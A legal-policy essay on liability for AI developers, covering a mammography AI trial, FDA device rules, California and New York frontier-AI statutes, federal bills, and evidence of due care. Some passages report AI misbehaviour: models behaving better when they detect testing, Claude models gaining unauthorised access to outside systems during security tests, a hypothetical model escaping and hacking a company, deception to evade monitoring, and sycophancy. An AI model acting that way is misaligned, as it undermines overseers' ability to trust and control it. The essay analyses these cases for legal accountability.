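A developer can show that a learned system works without explaining any of its answers. The best example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, which is the usual practice. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and did not cause more false alarms. In interim results, it also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

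For every 1,000 women with cancer, that works out as follows:

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists using AI | 805 | 195 |
| Two radiologists without AI | 738 | 262 |

So screening with AI missed about a quarter fewer cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have been alike in other ways, so we can conclude that the AI helped without understanding the model's weights. In a design defect case, this would be a very strong answer to a plaintiff who said that the hospital should not have used the tool.

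Even if a trial like this had tested the tool that missed Ms Lee's cancer, it wouldn't settle her case. The averages don't show how the 195 missed cancers overlap with the 262. Perhaps two radiologists would also have missed all 195, or would have found every one. To prove causation, Ms Lee would need an expert to look at her mammogram and say whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. She could also propose a better design, such as adding a second radiologist, but that would give up much of the saving in labour.

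The trial has limits as evidence of benefit too. Cancers found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone. The result also comes from one version of the software, with Swedish radiologists reading the images. A developer that retrains the model needs some reason to think the result still holds, which a good change control plan could provide.

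### Sharkey's device model

Sharkey thinks medical devices offer a good model for AI liability in general. Regulators and courts already share the work of making devices safe, and the FDA has had to adapt its methods to machine-learned devices that change after sale. She wants the agency to rely less on review before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. In the meantime, lawsuits would keep supplying regulators with information about new risks, and the threat of damages would give developers a reason to be careful.

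The current system gives the model considerable support. *Lohr* preserves that flow of information for the 96 per cent of AI devices that the FDA cleared rather than approved. *Riegel* cuts much of it off for approved devices, so Sharkey's argument would be weaker if approval became the normal route for AI.

The FDA is considering a shift of the kind she recommends. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, adds that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper doesn't propose any change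 in policy.

### Testing a model with no single intended use

The main objection to Sharkey's approach is that device law starts from an intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have just one. The Swedish researchers knew what to measure because the tool they studied reads mammograms, but people ask ChatGPT about chest pain, divorce and Python. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says the agency may have difficulty classifying a generative device by risk if its intended use isn't well defined. It adds that companies generally don't intend the underlying foundation models to be medical devices.

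The amount of testing needed also grows with the number of uses. By the rule of three, a developer needs 3,000 test cases without a failure to show that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 cases at one task. The developer of a chatbot that answers 200 kinds of medical question would need 600,000 to show the same for each kind. A computer can easily generate that many conversations, but doctors would have to grade many of the answers, or at least check the software that graded them.

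One response is to test each finished product instead of the model inside it. Covington reports that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate their finished devices, while the company that made the foundation model could voluntarily file information about it with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove its own product was safe. This approach works for a hospital that buys a triage tool built on a general model, but it doesn't address people who take their symptoms directly to a general chatbot.

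Another response is to treat the model more like a doctor. Lenz describes an FDA proposal for tests modelled on medical training, licensing and supervised practice. Medical students, like these models, don't have a single intended use, and an exam covers only a sample of what they will meet. But examiners can assume that a student who answers hard questions about the heart will usually handle easy ones. Learned systems fairly often answer hard questions and fail easy ones, so a model's exam results are a weaker guide to how it will handle questions that weren't on the exam.

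Ramakrishnan points out that most legal writing on AI liability, including Sharkey's article, deals with narrow models such as those in medical devices and cars. He thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible enough to cover whatever they turn out to do. A jury can ask what uses the developer should have expected, including ones it didn't intend. If a company's own logs show millions of people asking its chatbot about their symptoms each week, the company should be testing the answers, even if it states that the chatbot isn't for medical advice.

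## Bills and statutes on developers' duty of care

A medical device maker can find out what the FDA requires it to prove, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot mostly has to guess what a jury will later consider reasonable. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have defined a duty of care for developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans, while several proposals in Congress would rely on lawsuits. These laws and proposals differ a good deal in how well a developer could tell in advance what compliance requires.

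### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It dealt only with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it would not have covered a single injury like Winters's embolism.

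Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it in its own business, so the duty would have covered even models that were never sold.

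AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, includes four factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. All four were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol,
- how faithfully the developer followed it,
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and
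- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

A developer can be fairly sure in advance only about the second factor. The third is industry custom, which is hard to identify when there are about five leading developers. The first and fourth concern quality, for which the bill set no minimum. A state agency would have had to publish guidance by 2027, which might have helped.

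An earlier version of SB 1047 was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, it used a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. This is nearly impossible to show by testing, since a clean test record can't rule out rare failures. Developers can meet a standard of reasonable care more easily, but it is harder for them to know beforehand whether they have met it.

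Only the state's Attorney General could have enforced the duty. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for later violations. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or an injunction before anyone was hurt, which is especially useful when a developer could not pay for the disaster it risks.

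### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill required little more than what responsible companies already promised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarises the bill's main requirement as a reasonable written plan, which the developer follows and publishes along with its test results. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but usually nobody can enforce it until after an injury, whereas the bill would have let the state act earlier.

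OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Many critics were worried about openly released models, because the original developer would have stayed responsible for copies that other people altered using less than $10 million of computing power, the limit Mowshowitz gives. If a company published its weights and a stranger spent $50,000 training the safeguards away, the company would still have needed to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from that copy. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, and that the company didn't have to be able to shut down copies outside its control. But if nobody knows how to make safeguards survive retraining, reasonable care might mean keeping a dangerous model's weights private. Critics saw that as a threat to open research, while supporters saw it as a sensible response to the danger.

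Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so the computing threshold was also the clearest part of the bill. A test based on actual risk would be more accurate, but developers would have more trouble predicting whether it covered them.

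### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The version legislators had passed banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

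The current texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, are nearly the same in most respects:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
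| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a state office for filing failures |
| Highest penalty for breaching the main duty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Smaller developers of equally large models must report serious incidents and publish a more basic report, but the main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to the larger companies.

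A developer can tell fairly precisely how to comply with these laws, because they specify the ten topics and the deadlines. New York's law is slightly less predictable, because the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements.

But neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and can be fined for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Both legislatures noted in their findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but neither law makes due care a duty.

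The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that promised a test in its framework and then skipped it to save $5 million would face penalties for that breach of at most $1 million in California and, if it were a repeat offender, $3 million in New York. It would still be $1 million better off, unless the states could show further violations, such as a false statement that it had run the test.

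The two laws also cover fewer incidents than SB 1047 would have. In Ramakrishnan's case, an internally deployed model escapes and hacks another company. SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report this to the Attorney General if the escape increased the risk of critical harm. Under the newer laws, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

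A sycophantic chatbot is even less likely to qualify as a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that gave fatal advice to 500 people in 500 separate conversations would not obviously meet that definition.

Supporters can point out that the laws give governments and injured people information they could not otherwise get, without requiring officials to decide how safe a model should be. The laws also cover dangers from a developer's own use of its models, which product liability largely does not. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, and New York's will require the same.

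Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that too much was lost in the negotiations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut their models down. It also recorded that late amendments lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and narrowed the definition of an incident.

Neither law lets injured people sue for a violation, but both leave existing claims alone. A plaintiff could therefore still cite a broken promise in a framework as evidence of negligence. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature passed the statute to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. That argument would be much stronger if a developer skipped a safety test than if it published a report a day late.

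### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill became law in October 2025 after a 78–0 vote in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026.

Defendants sometimes argue that someone else's independent act came between their carelessness and the injury. For example, if a burglar uses a ladder that a builder carelessly left outside, the builder may blame the burglar. AB 316 stops a developer from making this causation argument about its own model.

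The developer can still raise other defences, including ones based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It can argue that Winters would have stayed in his recliner anyway, or that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. A developer sued over emergent misalignment that occurred before 2025 could argue that nobody had foreseen the effect, though not that "the model did it by itself". The two arguments may rest on much of the same evidence, so judges will have to decide which one a developer is making.

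Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes its prohibition of the autonomy defence as narrow. Courts were arguably unlikely to accept that defence anyway, since a model is not a person who can take the blame. The bill makes clear before a trial that the defence is unavailable, so plaintiffs don't have to argue the point, but it doesn't help developers decide how much testing is enough.

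### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025. Unlike the state laws, it sets no minimum size. It covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including many programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Its definition of "developer" includes someone who writes such software for personal use.

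The bill would largely end the argument that nobody designed a learned system's behaviour. Its definition of "design" includes training, testing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result from the usual development process. A developer might still argue that one bizarre answer in a million is not a usual result of development, but that argument would be hard to make about a tendency found in every copy of the model.

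An injured person could sue a developer on four grounds:

1. It failed to take reasonable care in the design.
2. It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not live up to an express promise.
4. The product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way.

The fourth ground imposes strict liability and uses wording from section 402A of the Second Restatement. The rules for design claims come mostly from the Third Restatement. The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury may also infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

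The bill attaches the alternative-design requirement to the first ground but does not mention it under the fourth. A plaintiff whose expert, like Mary Cummings in the Tesla case, could not say how to fix the software would plead the fourth ground and argue that it requires no alternative design. The developer would reply that the requirement covers any complaint about a design, because otherwise it would be pointless. Both readings are plausible, so a developer could not be sure which test its model had to pass.

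Complying with safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but would not protect it from liability. Breaking an applicable regulation would make the product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. The Act would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier. A developer can't change its past conduct to comply with a new law, although much of this one resembles duties that already exist in many states.

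Under the bill, state and federal attorneys general could also sue, and the remedies include damages, injunctions and legal fees. Recovering fees could matter a good deal to plaintiffs who need expensive experts. "Harm" includes purely financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so the bill covers much more than the bodily injury and property damage in the American Law Institute's project.

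The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act One Pager*, argues that the bill gives companies an incentive to build safe systems without prescribing particular steps. That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, and the developer usually knows better than Congress which precautions will work. The drawback is that a company may not learn which steps were necessary until it loses a case. A large developer can treat that as a business risk, but a hobbyist who wrote a program for personal use probably can't.

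### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat frontier models as products, even if the developer supplies them as a service, and their developers as manufacturers under the state's existing product liability law. An injured person could then sue the developer as they could sue the manufacturer of a car or a ladder.

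A model counts as "frontier" if it can work in at least two areas of thought and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to critical infrastructure. This definition avoids Newsom's objection to judging models by their size. But a fairly small chatbot can hold a conversation, write a plan and perhaps severely harm a vulnerable user, so its developer might not know whether the law applied.

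To decide whether a model was defective, a court would apply the usual tests and also consider three groups of factors:

- **Control.** Could a person understand, direct and override the model in time to prevent the harm?
- **Safety and security.** Did the developer assess risks, protect the weights, guard against misuse and monitor the model after release?
- **Testing.** Were the tests rigorous and independent enough for the model's abilities and foreseeable uses?

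These factors partly address Ramakrishnan's complaint that product liability distracts jurors from how a developer tests and supervises its model. A company with good detection software but too few staff to read the alerts could lose a product claim because its monitoring was poor. The drawback is that "defective" then describes the developer's conduct as well as the product, which makes the claim more like one for negligence.

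The bill gives developers a useful checklist, but many items depend on words such as "reasonable" and "commensurate". The more detailed considerations suggest that the control factor requires operators to have enough information about the model's behaviour to spot risks and step in. If "understand" in that factor instead meant explaining why the weights produced an answer, no current developer could fully satisfy it.

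A developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If it couldn't produce them, the court could infer that the missing records would have hurt its case. This inference would help the man whose chatbot's developer skipped a safety test, but only in showing that the model was defective. He would still have to prove that the defect caused his injury.

The Institute mainly argues that developers alone control the training data, tests and safeguards, yet often use contracts to pass liability on to businesses that can't inspect the model. Its bill would make those contract terms unenforceable and allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one responsible company. A deployer might reasonably object that it could end up paying for a developer's bad training decision if the developer went bankrupt, even though it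 could try to recover the developer's share.

The bill also goes further than AB 316. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design, and following industry practice or government rules would not be a sufficient defence on its own. Developers will object that they could do everything regulators required and still lose. Supporters can answer that ordinary tort law usually works that way, and that the companies know more about their models than regulators do. Unlike some other proposals, the bill would not offer a safe harbour to developers that pass outside verification.

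### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a federal proposal on 18 March 2026 that combines several of these approaches. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covers copyright, children's safety and online platforms. According to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), Blackburn had worked with the White House on the proposal and expected further negotiation.

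The draft contains a duty of care. ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) quotes its requirement that chatbot developers "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of their products to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the law that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

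Another part would let injured people sue over defective design, failure to warn and broken promises. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes these lawsuits in terms that closely follow the AI LEAD Act. A third part would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment. Barnes & Thornburg put the fine for refusing at no less than $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

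| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute model bill | Blackburn draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of almost any AI system | Developers of general models capable of serious harm | Chatbot developers for the duty of care; AI developers generally for product claims |
| Standard | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | State product liability law with extra factors | Reasonable care, plus claims like those in the AI LEAD Act |
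| Who may sue | Attorneys general and injured people | Anyone with a claim under state product law | Federal Trade Commission for the duty of care; attorneys general and private parties for product claims |
| Treatment of state law | Stronger state protections allowed | Adds to existing state law | General state law survives |

ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that the duty's vague wording would expose developers to a "minefield of litigation". It expects companies to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. It also fears that a similar duty for online platforms would lead them to restrict helpful material about suicide, addiction and eating disorders. This last concern is serious because, as the health chatbot showed, refusals can hurt people.

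The complaint about vagueness is weaker, since "reasonable care" is already the standard in ordinary negligence cases. The change is that a federal agency could enforce it before a jury had found that anyone was injured. That could make the duty clearer, because an agency can publish guidance much faster than juries can settle a question through verdicts. But new commissioners might interpret the same words differently after an election.

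Senator Marsha Blackburn argues that the country needs "one federal rulebook" that protects children and others while letting companies innovate (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mike Davis of the Article III Project, one of the supporters quoted in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, praises the idea of a single national framework. Barnes & Thornburg doubts that the draft would create one, because it preserves generally applicable state law, including the common law. A chatbot developer could comply with every federal rule in the draft and still face negligence claims under the laws of 50 states.

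### The autumn 2026 proposals and federal override

In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability would make it especially important for developers to know in advance what reasonable care requires. A fine may be acceptable for a company that misjudges this, but a prison sentence for an engineer who makes the same mistake would be hard to defend unless the law also required recklessness or intent.

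Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test would give developers more certainty than a general duty of care, because few models would meet it. Safety advocates objected for much the same reason, and called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

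In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A developer could easily plan for a fixed wait, but would need to know what counts as "risky" or "much stronger". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that leading companies will favour rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Amodei's supporters can reply that the rules would bind Anthropic too, and that the companies closest to the danger have useful knowledge about it.

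Any of these federal proposals could displace state law. The Daily Signal reports that Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling White House officials to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state AI laws. The White House published its framework two days after Blackburn's draft, and the two differ on whether a chatbot's developer should be responsible for its safety. A president can't repeal state statutes by executive order, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override as of early December 2026.

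The wording of an override of state law would matter more to injured people than almost anything else in a federal bill. If Congress displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might no longer apply, but Winters could still sue for negligence. If it barred state "requirements" for AI safety, developers would cite *Riegel*, the catheter case, to argue that the word also covers negligence and strict liability claims. That argument would be especially strong if a federal agency had reviewed the model before release. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company has said this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

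## Evidence that would show due care

California and New York let developers choose their own safeguards, so after an injury a jury still has to decide whether those safeguards were reasonable. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files. A plaintiff gets it through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand relevant material from the other. To prove it was careful, a developer has to create these records before anyone is hurt, because jurors will rightly distrust a file its lawyers assembled afterwards.

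### Tests matched to the harm

A pre-release test is good evidence that a developer took care over the harm it measured, but weak evidence of care over other harms. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). At trial, the weight of this evidence will depend largely on how closely the testing resembled Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, which his parents say went on for months.

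Suppose a test sends a model single messages about suicide, and it handles 99 per cent of them properly. If a user sends 200 such messages and each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad reply is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A model with an excellent score could still fail most of its heaviest users. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so the true failure rate could be even higher. A better test would simulate the whole conversation.

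Even a well-matched test can mislead, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March in its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same problem among its limitations. Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the *Risk Report*, this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research.

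A judge can exclude a test whose conditions differ too much from those of the accident, as Judge Bloom did with Tesla's daytime braking tests. Otherwise the jury decides how much the test proves. A test of short conversations would probably be admissible in a case like the Raines', and their expert would then explain what it left out.

### Who approved the release, and why

A good release record protects a developer against being judged in hindsight, because it shows what the people in charge knew at the time. Before testing starts, the developer writes down which results would stop the launch. After testing, the developer records the remaining failures, staff objections, and the reasons for launching anyway.

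Plaintiffs are already basing claims on such decisions. The Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ramakrishnan reports that another complaint, by First County Bank, accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. These allegations are unproven. If internal emails confirm them, the emails will support claims for punitive damages as well as negligence.

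Release records can also make a careful company look reckless. In a company with hundreds of researchers, somebody will object to almost every launch. If ten launches each drew a serious warning and one ended badly, the jury will hear the warning that came true and perhaps none of the others. The developer's best answer is to show how it handled all ten. Records can overstate a company's care too, especially if a lawyer drafted them after the executives had set the launch date.

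Courts generally admit employees' emails about their work as evidence against their employer. Confidential legal advice is privileged, so the plaintiff can't see it, but a company can't make an engineer's test report privileged by copying in a lawyer.

### Rivals' practices and technical standards

If a rival already used a precaution, the precaution was evidently feasible. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer can't win just because no rival used a precaution. Comparisons with rivals mislead if the rival adopted the precaution only after the accident. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could give these comparisons more weight. Under this proposal, a developer would pay extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it tortiously caused a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

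Technical standards offer a comparison that doesn't depend on one rival. Three are likely to come up in court:

| Standard | What it asks for | What compliance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary steps to govern, map, measure and manage risks | Which risks are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | A documented system for managing AI, which an outside auditor can certify | Whether a particular model is safe |
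| UL 4600 (2020), for self-driving cars and other autonomous products | A safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its use | How safe is safe enough |

A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerously sycophantic chatbot, because the certificate concerns the company's procedures. A safety case is more useful to a jury because it has to connect each safety claim to evidence, so an expert can point to the claim that failed. A chatbot's developer could borrow this method from UL 4600, although that standard wasn't written for chatbots.

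In negligence cases, courts usually admit evidence that a defendant followed or ignored a voluntary standard, and let the jury decide how much it matters. Some states treat strict liability differently. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a judge's decision to exclude evidence that a scaffold met industry standards. If a developer were sued there on both grounds, a certificate showing that its system met a standard might be admitted for the negligence claim but not for the strict liability claim.

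### The developer's own framework

A developer's published safety framework is evidence of what the developer thought necessary and possible. A developer that promised a test and skipped it can hardly argue that the test was impractical. But courts don't generally treat a company's own policy as the legal standard of care. If they did, a company that promised ten tests and ran nine would be worse off than one that promised two and ran both.

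Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's August report also records new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

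If a developer relaxes a safety threshold, a plaintiff would argue that it did so as its models approached it. The developer would argue that it set the original threshold before anyone knew what a sensible one was. Both happen, and the dates help to show which occurred. A change that follows new evidence, with reasons written down at the time, is much easier to defend than one made in the week of a launch.

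### Breaking a statute, and obeying one

Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse is itself a breach of the duty of care. The jury doesn't weigh the burden of precautions against the risk, because the legislature has already done so. The rule applies only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it protects. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Judge Cardozo applied the rule to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required.

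Breaching a legal requirement does not always make someone liable for the harm that follows. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens required by law, and a storm washed them overboard. The owner of the sheep lost the lawsuit because the purpose of the pens was to stop disease from spreading.

Winters would have the same problem if he relied on California's SB 53. That law is aimed at catastrophes, so a broken promise under it wouldn't make OpenAI negligent per se towards a man with an embolism. If a developer skipped a promised test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and an attacker used the model to kill 200 people, the victims' families would have a much better argument. They would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack. In California, breaking the statute would only raise a presumption of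 negligence, which the developer could rebut.

Plaintiffs might also try to prove carelessness by arguing that a chatbot practised medicine without a licence. New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), holding that a chiropractor's lack of a licence didn't prove that he had treated his patient carelessly.

Obeying a statute is evidence of care, but courts usually treat the statute as a minimum. Publishing a required framework on time proves only that the developer met the deadline. The main exception is a federal law that displaces state claims, as medical device law did in *Riegel*.

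### Monitoring, incident response and logs

Good monitoring shows that a developer kept looking for problems after release. This evidence is easy to overrate, because a developer that finds no incidents may have searched badly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, staff assembling material for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage that flagged 9.2 million for Claude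 to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small test. If the search catches a share *s* of such incidents, it finds all four with probability *s*⁴, and that is at least 5 per cent whenever:

*s* ≥ 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

So the result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of them. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which made them easier to find.

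A defendant in this position could point to thorough work after the discovery and to logs kept long enough to reveal a seven-month-old incident. A plaintiff would ask why nobody had checked the internet connection. The plaintiff might add that, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had also gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers.

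Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. In federal court, if it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable. If it loses them through carelessness, the remedies are milder, and a company that routinely deleted its logs before any dispute arose may face none. The duty can include old model weights, which an expert would need to run a test that the developer skipped. Preserving records can also conflict with users' privacy. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the company objected on its users' behalf.

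### Why later fixes usually stay out

If a shop repairs a broken step the day after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was careless. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 applies the same limit to proving product defects and missing warnings. One reason for the rule is that companies might delay repairs if juries treated them as confessions. Another is that a repair proves little about earlier fault, since people learn from accidents.

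The rule has exceptions that let a plaintiff use a later fix to contradict a witness or, if the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, to show that it was. If a developer tells jurors that no filter could have caught the fatal reply, they may therefore hear about the filter the developer installed a week later.

The rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025. Someone hurt by that version on 26 April couldn't normally use the withdrawal to prove negligence. Winters was hurt in July, so the rule wouldn't stop him from using the withdrawal. He would still have to show that it was relevant to a later version.

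Many courts also exclude evidence of a fix but not evidence of the investigation behind it. OpenAI's published explanation, which calls the launch "the wrong call", might therefore be admissible even where evidence of the withdrawal is not.

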